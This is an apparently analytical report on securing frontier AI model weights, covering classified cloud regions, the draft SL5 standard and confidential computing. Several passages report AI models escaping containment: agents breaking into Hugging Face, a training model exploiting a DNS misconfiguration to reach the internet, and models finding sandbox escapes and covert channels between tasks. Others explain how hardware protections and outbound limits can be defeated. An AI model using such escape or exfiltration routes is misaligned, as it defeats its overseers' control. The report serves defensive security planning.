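|---|---|---|
| Identity signing keys that exist only in this region, stored in tamper-resistant hardware, and a list of every key the region accepts | Microsoft's business mail accepted a stolen consumer key | Written answers by contract; independent testing probably only by a government |
| Nationality and location of everyone who enters or dictates commands, with a record of each session | Escorts pasted in commands from engineers in China | By contract; federal background checks only by a government |
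| Complete logs at no extra charge | The Commerce Department lacked the logs that would have revealed its break-in | By contract |
| Prompt notice of incidents, including those in the provider's offices | Russian hackers found customers' secrets in Microsoft's own email | By contract, except for details the government classifies |
| Notice of major changes | A change to Microsoft's mail system in 2022 let the consumer key work | By contract |
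| Rights to inspect and test | An outside researcher found the flaw that opened almost any Entra ID tenant | By contract for the lab's own servers; probably only by a government for the layers below |
| A tested way to leave | The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Claude | By contract, unless the weights have become classified |

**Signing keys.** The lab should ask who generates the signing keys, whether any copy exists outside the region, how often the provider replaces them and who can add a new one to the accepted list. Government approval doesn't settle these questions, given the gaps that the Review Board found in federal standards. According to DISA, the National Security Agency does evaluate services that store customers' encryption keys. The evaluation takes at least three months and includes an analysis of the service's design, but the agency accepts the provider's word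 where testing isn't feasible. A lab should ask to see the result, but those encryption keys are different from the identity system's signing keys.

**Staff.** Everyone with access to an IL6 system must be a US citizen, so the lab mainly needs to know about engineers who advise from outside. The Pentagon already requires providers to keep a record of escorted sessions, so a provider should be able to give the lab the same record for its own servers.

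**Logs.** Under DISA's rules, the provider owns the logs of how a customer uses the service unless the contract specifies otherwise, and the contract determines which logs the customer gets. The lab should list each log it needs in the contract: sign-ins, uses of encryption keys, every opening of the weight files, outbound transfers and access by the provider's staff. It should also keep a copy of the logs where the provider's administrators can't erase it, and pay someone to read them, as the State Department did before the Storm-0558 intrusion.

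FedRAMP's new rules cut the deadline for reporting some incidents to 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A private tenant in a Secret region would need its own contract clause on incident reporting. The clause should cover the provider's office systems as well as the region, and require a written account of the cause and a correction if that account proves wrong. Since a contract can't override classification, the clause can name a cleared person at the lab to receive the notice.

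DISA requires providers to give the Defense Department 30 days' notice of significant changes, and six months' notice if the provider may change owners. A lab could ask to receive both notices at the same time as the department.

A provider can let a lab attack the servers it rents, but would probably not let it attack the control plane or the hypervisor, because a test that goes wrong could disrupt other tenants' classified work. With permission, the lab could still run some harmless checks, such as presenting a token from its commercial account and confirming that the region rejects it. For the control plane and hypervisor, the lab should ask the provider to let a cleared expert read the assessor's latest report and the list of unfixed flaws.

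The contract should also require the provider to confirm that what it told the government is true and complete. A private customer can only sue over false statements, so it needs the provider's statements in writing. Federal prosecutors can bring charges. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 they announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors haven't accused Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

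The government can also withdraw an authorization, but DISA calls this "an extreme measure" and would first try to resolve the problem with the provider. The GCC High case suggests that officials find it hard to refuse a product once many agencies depend on it. Before it signs a contract, a lab can more simply threaten to take its business to another provider.

If a lab alone controls its encryption keys, it can delete them when it leaves the provider, which makes its stored weights and any backups unreadable. Some services keep a deleted key recoverable for a while, and DISA requires the provider to say for how long. Deleting the keys does not affect any unencrypted copy that someone made while the model was running.

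Before moving the real weights in, the lab should rehearse the whole process of removing them, using a dummy file of the same size. It should request permission to take the file out, time the transfer, start a model at the new site and check that the old servers are empty. The lab would also learn which official has to approve outbound transfers, and it should get that official's written agreement to release weights that have never been exposed to classified data.

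## How far frontier labs already depend on cloud providers

Most frontier labs already keep their weights on cloud providers' machines, so moving into a classified region would not be the first time a lab trusted a provider with them. Anthropic keeps copies of Claude in the data centers of at least three cloud companies, and OpenAI rents from more. Google is the exception because it is a cloud provider itself.

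### Where the weights are now

Anthropic sells Claude through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A server can't answer a question without the weights in its memory, so each of these channels needs at least one copy. There are probably many more copies, since Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions. According to the documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff operate and the model's developer can't access.

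Anthropic trains on rented machines too. In October 2025, Amazon finished Project Rainier, a cluster it built for Anthropic with nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips. The same month, Google agreed to supply up to a million of its own AI chips, and in November Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. All three providers have invested in Anthropic or agreed to, so a theft that damaged the company would cost them money, but they also develop competing models.

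Anthropic has started building its own data centers. In November 2025, it announced $50 billion of them in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. In October 2026, Anthropic added security goals for its data centers because it was doing more of its own construction and more "bare-metal" deployments. On a bare-metal server, the customer's software runs directly on the machine, without the layer of the provider's software called a hypervisor, but whoever runs the building still has physical access to the machine.

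Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI also had arrangements with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Even a single site can involve several companies. In Abilene, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle runs the servers and OpenAI uses them. Microsoft's role is unusual because it goes beyond hosting. An October 2025 agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including the right to use them in its own products.

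Google trains Gemini on its own chips, mostly in its own data centers. But since August 2025, customers have been able to run Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which Google installs in a customer's building. Some copies of Gemini may therefore be in rooms that Google doesn't guard.

The table shows what the companies had announced by the end of 2025, with Claude's sales channels as of July 2026.

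| Model | Outside suppliers of computing | How customers reach it | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Fluidstack | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry | Mostly the providers'; its own planned in Texas and New York |
| GPT | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon | OpenAI's own service, Microsoft Azure | Rented, including Abilene |
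| Gemini | None for most work | Google's own services, racks in customers' buildings | Mostly Google's |

A computing contract shows where a lab could put a model but doesn't confirm that the lab has put one there. OpenAI, for example, might keep its best model at one or two sites and run older ones elsewhere. At least two outside companies, and perhaps five, must hold copies of some GPT models. At least three must hold copies of some Claude models.

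With so few providers, one company's security affects several labs at once. Anthropic's *frontier model security*, an older policy statement, suggested that governments could use this by putting security requirements into their contracts with cloud providers, which would have an effect similar to broad regulation. But a single failure at a large provider could expose the weights of competing labs.

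### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic had broken its own security policy by keeping Claude's weights in ordinary cloud data centers. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work. The policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and Habryka was referring to the version that took effect on May 14, 2025.

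That version required stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. The relevant level was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic first applied it that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Habryka's argument has five premises:

1. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," and included corporate espionage teams among those attackers.
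2. The promise covers espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic did exclude about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, if they could develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka thought the three companies didn't fit that description, partly because their teams wouldn't need such flaws.
3. Claude's weights are in these companies' ordinary data centers. He inferred this from the long list of regions where customers can use the model.
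4. A senior executive could give a team almost unlimited access to those machines, for example by having the access records changed or by redirecting a new Claude server to a machine the team controlled.
5. With that access, a competent team could read the weights out of a running server.

If all five are true, Anthropic was not protected against a group of attackers it had promised to stop. Habryka wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all, though he did not think the company had been especially reckless.

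Habryka also considered such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. One critic replied that it would be a felony and would cost a company like Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka responded that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. The critic is probably right about the odds, but Anthropic had promised to withstand certain attackers whether or not they were likely to try.

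### The reply from Anthropic's side

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including on cloud platforms, and has made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners.

His colleague Holden Karnofsky argued instead that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He relied on a footnote in which Anthropic promised to limit the risk from "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones, meaning those who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights." Anthropic narrowed its promise this way in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

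Karnofsky understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorized access. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their own customers. At the current level of AI capability, he worried mainly about terrorists and thought security against opportunistic attackers was enough to deal with them.

Habryka answered that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean the company's own people. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky disputed the number because he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights.

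Karnofsky then clarified that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorized to access the weights, and said he didn't know why the footnote referred to systems instead. He thought the promise did cover a provider's employees who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought this unlikely, and the discussion ended there.

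The main remaining question is whether it is technically possible for a provider's executive to get the weights out of a running machine without authorization. Amazon says the design of its Nitro servers prevents its staff from reading customers' data, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, as a sign that ordinary data centers weren't yet good enough.

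| Premise | Did Anthropic's side dispute it? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams | No | Yes, in the published policy |
| The promise covered teams at its own cloud providers | Only for people with authorized access | Partly, because the wording is ambiguous |
| The weights are in ordinary cloud data centers | No | Partly, because the regions are public but the special protections are not |
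| An executive could arrange access to the machines | It doubted that one would try | No |
| A team with that access could extract the weights | Yes | No |

Habryka has the better reading of the footnote, because Anthropic attached it to the words "internal employees." But he can't show that Anthropic broke its promise without the last premise, and the evidence on that is private. It includes the design of the servers that run Claude, the contracts with the providers and the access logs. Clinton's assurance depends on the same private evidence. The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards." An outsider would need to see that documentation to settle the dispute.

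### What Anthropic commits to now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For its own part, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

The main sections of Anthropic's new policy don't list attackers that the company promises to stop, and they have no clause on third-party environments. A senior official still has to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. In its separate safety roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to stay highly protected against most attackers, but can't guarantee how well its defenses will work. Habryka's argument would be hard to repeat against this version because the policy no longer contains a specific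 promise that Anthropic could break. The lack of a specific promise also makes the policy less useful for judging the risk from providers.

Anthropic recommends that labs defend against state attackers with security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the few experts who know how to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Labs that followed this recommendation would still be one level below SL5, which is what a lab would want from an air-gapped site.

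Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Such a regime could cover the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI models. It might remove a rival's reason to steal weights, but the provider's staff would keep their access, and a foreign agency could still recruit one of them.

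Anthropic also recommends controls on insiders with the highest level of access, including a lab's own chief executive. It mentions employees and contractors but doesn't make clear whether the controls would cover a cloud provider's technicians.

Anthropic says its contracts require vendors hosting its data or infrastructure to have a documented security program, independent audits and recognized certifications. These are reasonable minimum terms, but they wouldn't distinguish a very secure provider from an average one. Microsoft, for example, had audits and certifications when hackers used its stolen signing key in 2023.

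Most of the controls Anthropic has described publicly apply to its own staff and systems. In October 2024, it listed 17 measures it planned for ASL-3, such as giving staff only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, and planting fake weight files as bait for intruders. The cloud measures concerned Anthropic's own settings there, and none of the 17 covered the provider's staff. Anthropic may have stronger arrangements that it sensibly keeps secret, but a lab planning its own security can't copy them.

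Anthropic's public claims about risk also depend on the providers' security. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk that its models help individuals or small groups obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible." The report lists controls against weight theft among the protections for Anthropic's stronger models. If a provider's staff could easily take those weights, the rating would be too optimistic.

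### Anthropic's experiments with isolation

Anthropic has been studying whether it could work behind an air gap. In May 2026, it wrote that it might one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. But it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the first phase of the project from May to September so its staff could work on more ordinary security improvements.

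Anthropic reported that by October it had built prototype environments, run some of its work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and looked at which systems would take longest to change before it could operate behind an air gap. It had not focused on corresponding physical security. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future," but hasn't said whether these will be in its own buildings or a provider's. It also hasn't published the productivity figures, which would be very useful to a lab choosing between sites, since lost research time could easily cost more than the buildings.

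Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad set of security improvements, including the new goals for data centers, by July 1, 2027. It will therefore probably still depend heavily on its providers' security while its weights are becoming much more valuable.

### OpenAI's and Google's commitments

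In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework of this kind (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models with "High" capabilities. For models with "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework doesn't use RAND's scale, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers the controls are meant to stop.

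Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale and recommends security up to about SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. This is close to Anthropic's current recommendation.

Neither framework appears to single out a cloud provider's staff as a threat. This omission matters more for OpenAI than for Google. OpenAI has several providers, one of which has a license to its models. Google's data center staff are mostly its own employees or contractors, so it can apply the same rules to them as to everyone else with access to Gemini.

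### The right comparison for a lab

A frontier lab probably already accepts the main weaknesses of a classified region in its commercial cloud, including the provider's administrators, its software updates and its unpublished rules for signing keys. The lab is also connected to the internet. Comparing a classified region with an ideal air-gapped site mostly highlights the region's weaknesses, so the lab should ask how a move would change its present exposure, and the answer depends on the model.

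If a lab already sells a model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, putting it in Amazon's Secret region adds one more copy to defend. The region can make the model more secure only if the lab stops offering it elsewhere.

An unreleased model that the lab trains and runs entirely on Amazon's commercial machines is a better candidate for a classified region. The lab would still have to trust Amazon, but attackers could no longer reach the model over the internet, and cleared staff would run the machines. An executive who wanted to steal the weights would have more trouble finding help, because the helpers would risk their clearances as well as their jobs. Such a theft would still be possible, and the lab would still have few ways to check for one.

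If two or three providers hold copies of an unreleased model, moving it into one region would also reduce the number of companies the lab has to trust, but the lab would depend more on the one that remained. Anthropic says it deliberately spread its computing across three providers, which makes it easier to leave one that raises its prices or has a serious breach. A classified region would be more secure than these commercial arrangements, but the lab might not be able to leave it, because few companies operate such regions and the lab would need the government's cooperation to move its weights out.

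## Choosing between a government region, a lab's own air gap and a hardened commercial cloud

A lab that wants to protect its model weights better than an ordinary cloud account would has four realistic options. It can use a classified region, build its own air-gapped site, run a dedicated cluster without live internet access, or stay in a commercial cloud and use chips that keep data encrypted so the machine's operator can't read it. The right choice is different for storing a backup copy, serving a model to government users and running training.

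The most useful yardstick is the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, which describes in detail what a site would need in order to withstand a top-priority operation by a capable state.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues put everything that trains or runs a protected model on a network with no outside connections. The network can cover several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted lines. Each line runs through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

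The weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller groups of machines inside this network. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network line may join two enclaves directly. Training, answering prompts and studying a model's internals happen in an enclave because they need the weights. Only approved, signed programs run there, so an engineer can't open an interactive programming session in the enclave. She writes her code elsewhere, has it tested and signed, and then sends it in.

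Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Data too large to send within the limit leaves on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number for the limit because it depends on the model's size.

The buildings are modeled on the intelligence agencies' ICD 705 standard. They have double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and they contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Inside the shielded rooms, the racks that hold the weights sit in their own metal enclosures, which weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The enclosures are meant partly to stop eavesdroppers and partly to stop an advanced model from sending messages out by varying its chips' radio emissions, which may be possible.

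Staff fall into five levels of trust, and each higher level requires a deeper background check. Only people at the top level may enter the machine rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights.

The processor in an accelerator's host server can normally read the accelerator's memory. The draft's hardest requirement is for accelerators that control their own memory and shut out the host, even if an attacker has full administrative rights on it. They would also encrypt traffic between chips and refuse to run unsigned code. No chip on the market appears to do all of this. A lab would have to ask chip makers for these features years ahead, because they have to be in the design before production starts.

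Data from outside first goes to a separate staging area for automatic screening, because a poisoned document could corrupt a model that trains on it. Reviewers check what the screening flags. According to the paper, no available method reliably catches poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the nonprofit that hosts the project, gives a target of three to six months. It also predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

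### What SL5 would add to IL6

The finished SL5 standard will build on IL6, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet published the detailed comparison. Judging by DISA's published rules for IL6, the draft adds at least the following:

- No connections to outside networks, whereas an IL6 region accepts users from SIPRNet.
- A hardware limit on data leaving the machines that hold the weights.
- Only signed code on those machines, with no interactive programming.
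- Two people present in the machine rooms, and two approvals for sensitive work on the weights.
- Shielded racks as well as a secure building.
- Accelerators that can shut out their host machine.
- Screening of incoming data for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model.

A lab in a classified region could apply the rules on signed code and double approval to its own servers. It would need the provider's help for the outbound limit, the racks and the accelerators. It couldn't remove the region's connections to government networks, because other tenants need them.

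IL6 is stronger than the draft in two respects. It includes government background investigations, and an official outside the company approves the system. Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance this gives.

### OpenAI's training without live internet access

OpenAI uses a weaker form of isolation for its training runs. It rebuilt its research systems after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. Models in training now use a stored version of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI also blocks its training clusters' internet connections at both the network and cloud infrastructure levels and runs workloads in separate virtual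 machines, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网, 2026).

These barriers failed once, on September 20, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error in a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors caught it, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, doesn't claim the barriers are unbreakable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If a model reaches the internet again, the system is supposed to pause the work automatically, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.

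OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out. Its October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of weakness the models found: ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

A wrong setting in a DNS resolver could not have given the model internet access at a site with no outside network connection. OpenAI's clusters depend on many settings being right, and a capable model can keep testing them. But OpenAI could make the change in months, on machines it already used and without having to exclude its foreign researchers.

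The isolation also covers only part of a model's life, because after a safety review OpenAI's employees can use a new model that has access to the internet and the company's systems. OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain its models. They would also make remote theft harder, but the public descriptions don't address the staff of the cloud companies whose machines OpenAI rents.

### Confidential computing and its limits

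Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, and works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it is running and signs the record with a protected key.
3. The lab's own key server checks the record. It releases the key to the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is what the lab expects.
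4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory that the cloud company's administrators can't read.

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's projects. It would make it much harder for an administrator to copy the weights from his desk, and commercial clouds can use it without a special building.

The main weakness of a hardened commercial cloud is physical access. The weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, and according to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial products don't promise protection against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that needs less than $1,000 of equipment. They connected a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered a key that Intel's processors use to prove they are secure.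 An operator with such a key could make an unprotected machine appear safe to a lab's key server. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the host's processor to keep their memory separate, so a flaw in that processor can expose the accelerator. An attacker who controls the host may also be able to combine approved operations in a way that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues describe possible defenses, such as having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, but current products lack them.

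The lab still has to trust the chip maker, whose signed firmware enforces these protections. It also gets no protection from its own staff, since an employee who can change the lab's approved software could approve a version that copies the weights. Confidential computing therefore helps most against remote intruders and ordinary administrators, and is much less reliable against theft by a cloud company's executive, the case Habryka described.

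### The four options compared

The entries in the table are judgments based on public descriptions. They assume that the lab's own site follows the SL5 draft as far as a private company can.

| Control | Classified region | Lab's own air-gapped site | Dedicated cluster without live internet | Commercial cloud with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | No internet; government networks connect | None | Internet blocked by software and settings | Internet |
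| Limit on outbound data | By negotiation | Built into the hardware | Possible, but OpenAI hasn't described one | In software only |
| Identity system | Separate, run by the provider | Run by the lab | Depends on who runs the cluster | Provider's, though the lab keeps the key to the weights |
| Staff checks | Government clearances | Private checks | Private checks | Private checks |
| Work in pairs | By contract | Yes | By contract if rented | Only for the lab's own staff |
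| Building | Approved for classified work; shielding varies | Shielded rooms and racks | Ordinary data center | Ordinary data center |
| Accelerators that shut out the host | Not publicly known | Partly, with today's chips | Partly, if the lab turns the feature on | Partly, but not against physical attack |
| Other tenants | Yes | None | None | Usually |
| Outside approval | Government | None | None | Private auditors |
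| Research tools | Late and limited; cleared citizens only | What the lab brings in | Local tools and a stored web | Nearly all |
| Time to set up | Months to years | Years | Months | Weeks to months |

A lab could combine some of these measures. For example, it could use confidential computing in a classified region or on an offline cluster, so that an administrator would have to tamper with the hardware to read the weights instead of logging in. Before paying extra for this, the lab should check that the provider offers the feature on the accelerators it would get.

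### Borrowing the design or renting the region

A lab can copy most of a classified region's engineering without renting one. It can follow the government's published rules for secure buildings and set up a separate identity system whose signing keys never leave the site and which accepts no outside keys. The lab would then have answers to questions about keys that Amazon and Microsoft leave open for their classified regions. OpenAI has borrowed a few of these ideas for its offices. Dataconomy, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company keeps proprietary technology on offline computers, requires fingerprint scans in some areas and has a "deny-by-default" internet policy.

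A lab would find it harder to replace the government's background investigators. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modeled on the security clearance form, which a lab would check against sources it can lawfully use. The lab would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the job. But a private company can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't worked out how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how far laws in California and Illinois would let a lab monitor its employees. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

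Some equipment is also reserved for the government and its contractors, including encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher standard than the draft requires and chips from factories in a trusted supplier program. A lab with a defense contract might get some of this equipment for its classified work, but probably not for its commercial models.

For most purposes, a lab would lose more than it gained by renting a government region. Clearances would improve the checks on the provider's staff, but a lab that kept the weights at its own site wouldn't have to trust those people. It could admit far fewer people, choose them itself and give none of them unsupervised access to the weights. Renting might be the better choice for a lab that couldn't hire good security staff or already had evidence of spies in its workforce.

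The government could give labs counterintelligence help without hosting their weights. Nevo proposes that the intelligence agencies collect information on threats to AI labs, warn the labs in emergencies, and speed up security clearances for key employees so that they can read the warnings. He also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and real employees' credentials. These measures would help a lab with its own site as much as a tenant in a government region, so a lab should push for them whichever option it chooses.

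### Government-owned sites and NIST's draft

Nevo doubts that anyone will build a full SL5 data center without government support. He proposes that the Defense or Energy Department own such centers and run them through public-private partnerships, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The agencies would first study whether they could convert existing facilities. They would then build small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones, followed by full-scale facilities once the pilots worked. Only vetted people needed to run the site would have physical access.

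He expects the full program to cost tens of billions of dollars, which isn't extraordinary for frontier computing. Anthropic alone has announced $50 billion of data centers. The figure seems to include the whole facility, so a lab can't use it to work out how much the security would add to the cost of a site it was going to build anyway.

A pilot site could also house weights in an emergency. If a lab discovered after training that theft of its model would be dangerous, it could move the weights there instead of waiting years to build its own facility. Classified regions can't fill this role for commercial weights. Because the government would own the pilot site, a lab would want a written right to take its weights back.

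Private sites may soon have clearer rules to follow. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, published a first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and most supply chain questions to other work. It divides an AI data center into four zones, for outside access, management, computing and storage, and lists the threats, from stolen models to tampered firmware.

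Several of the threats matter when a lab is deciding whether to rent. An accelerator that isn't properly cleared after a job may expose leftover data to the next customer. Every server contains a small management processor that runs independently of the main operating system and can change how the machine starts. Anyone who controls these processors can take over a cluster from beneath the operating system, which gives the lab another reason to want control of the management network. Linking several data centers for one training run gives attackers more lines to intercept.

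NIST's draft suggests confidential computing and says some high-security centers can limit how fast data enters and leaves. But it doesn't say how low the limits should be or which attackers the measures would stop, so a lab can't use it in place of the SL5 draft. NIST's guidance also doesn't apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve it, so it would mostly affect labs' own sites and commercial clouds.

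*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that ordinary standards aren't enough because they weren't written with AI training in mind. For example, they say little about checkpoints, the portable copies of an unfinished model that a lab saves during training so that it can restart after a failure. The report recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST's existing catalog of security controls, as Thiergart and colleagues did in the SL5 draft.

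### Storing a backup of the weights

A backup only has to stay intact until it is needed. Nobody runs the model from it, so the weights can stay encrypted the whole time and the weak point of confidential computing doesn't apply. A thief can't use the encrypted files without the key, so the lab's main job is to protect the key.

A lab can split the key among five trusted employees so that any three can reconstruct it but two learn nothing about it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement for sensitive operations on the weights. An attacker would have to recruit or trick three people, and the lab could still recover the model if two of the five quit or died.

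The lab should keep encrypted copies of the weights on drives in two vaults it controls, in different cities, with no network connection. Drives for a 2-terabyte model cost hundreds of dollars, so almost all the expense is in the vaults, alarms and staff. Setting this up would probably take weeks or a few months, and researchers wouldn't lose any tools. A commercial cloud would be an acceptable second choice if the lab encrypted the files before uploading them and never gave the provider the key.

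A classified region would be the worst place for this backup. Commercial weights aren't eligible, and even with an exception, the lab would need an official's permission to retrieve its own backup.

The lab should rehearse a recovery on an offline machine at least once a year to check that it can still decrypt the backup. It should also delete old checkpoints or encrypt them in the same way, because an attacker could otherwise steal last month's checkpoint from an ordinary server.

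### Serving a restricted model to government users

Suppose a lab has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It doesn't sell the model to the public, but it wants defense agencies to use it. Where the lab should host the model depends on what the agencies will type into it.

If the users' questions are unclassified, the lab should keep the weights on its own protected cluster and let the agencies send questions over a network. This requires no new copy of the weights, and the lab keeps its monitoring and can switch the model off. The drawback is that the cluster needs an outside connection, but a gateway that accepts only short text and limits the amount of output would make this connection much harder to misuse.

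If the questions put to the model are classified, the model has to run in a classified cloud region, which is built for this purpose, or on a government computer. A lab's own site could accept such questions only with government approval and a connection to a classified network, and that connection would remove much of the site's isolation.

The computing would be affordable. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator per hour, one copy of a large model on 16 accelerators costs about $420,000 a year. A classified region will cost more, but even at three times that price, ten copies would cost under $13 million a year. The larger burdens are likely to be cleared staff and the months of government testing before each new version. The lab's researchers would keep all their tools because they would continue working on their own copy.

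Using a government region weakens security by adding another copy of the weights, which the lab has little control over once the government takes delivery. The lab should ask for hardware it doesn't share with other tenants, a strict limit on outgoing data and confidential computing. If the lab believes a state would mount a top-priority operation to steal this model, IL6 isn't enough, and the lab should supply a less capable version. Nevo's pilot sites would suit the full model better, since he intends them to run sensitive work for government clients.

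### Training the next model while AI agents do research

In this case, a lab wants to train its next model while 2,000 copies of its current one write code and run experiments. The weights of both models would be worth stealing, and the agents could try to escape.

A classified region doesn't work for the lab's training, because the work isn't classified, the region would probably be too small, and foreign researchers couldn't log in. A commercial cloud with confidential computing isn't enough either, because it hides the weights from the cloud company but doesn't stop an agent inside the protected machine from sending data out. That leaves the lab's own air-gapped site or a dedicated cluster without live internet access.

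A full SL5 site would be the safest option, but researchers could no longer experiment interactively with the protected weights, which is how many of them find out why a training run has gone wrong. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule against linking enclaves might prevent labs from training one model across several sites. The agents would be somewhat less restricted, because the draft lets them run experimental code without full human review in confined machines outside the weight enclaves but still inside the air gap.

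The agents' output makes the outbound limit harder to set. If each of the 2,000 copies writes 100 tokens a second, or about 400 bytes, together they produce 69 gigabytes a day. An outgoing line with room for all that text could also carry a 2-terabyte model out of the enclave in 29 days, or a version compressed to a quarter of the size in about a week. The draft suggests keeping the agents' reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the results. If the results are a tenth of the text, the theft would take 290 days, or 72 for the compressed version. That helps, but 72 days is not a comfortable margin, and each copy of the model may serve several agents at once and write much more. The lab would also need to check the content of what leaves.

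OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the expense and delay an offline cluster can cause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. By August, the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and many other jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment. The 11-day stop in September added to these delays. OpenAI hasn't published how many chips stood idle, but at $3 an hour each, 100,000 unused accelerators would waste about $79 million in 11 days.

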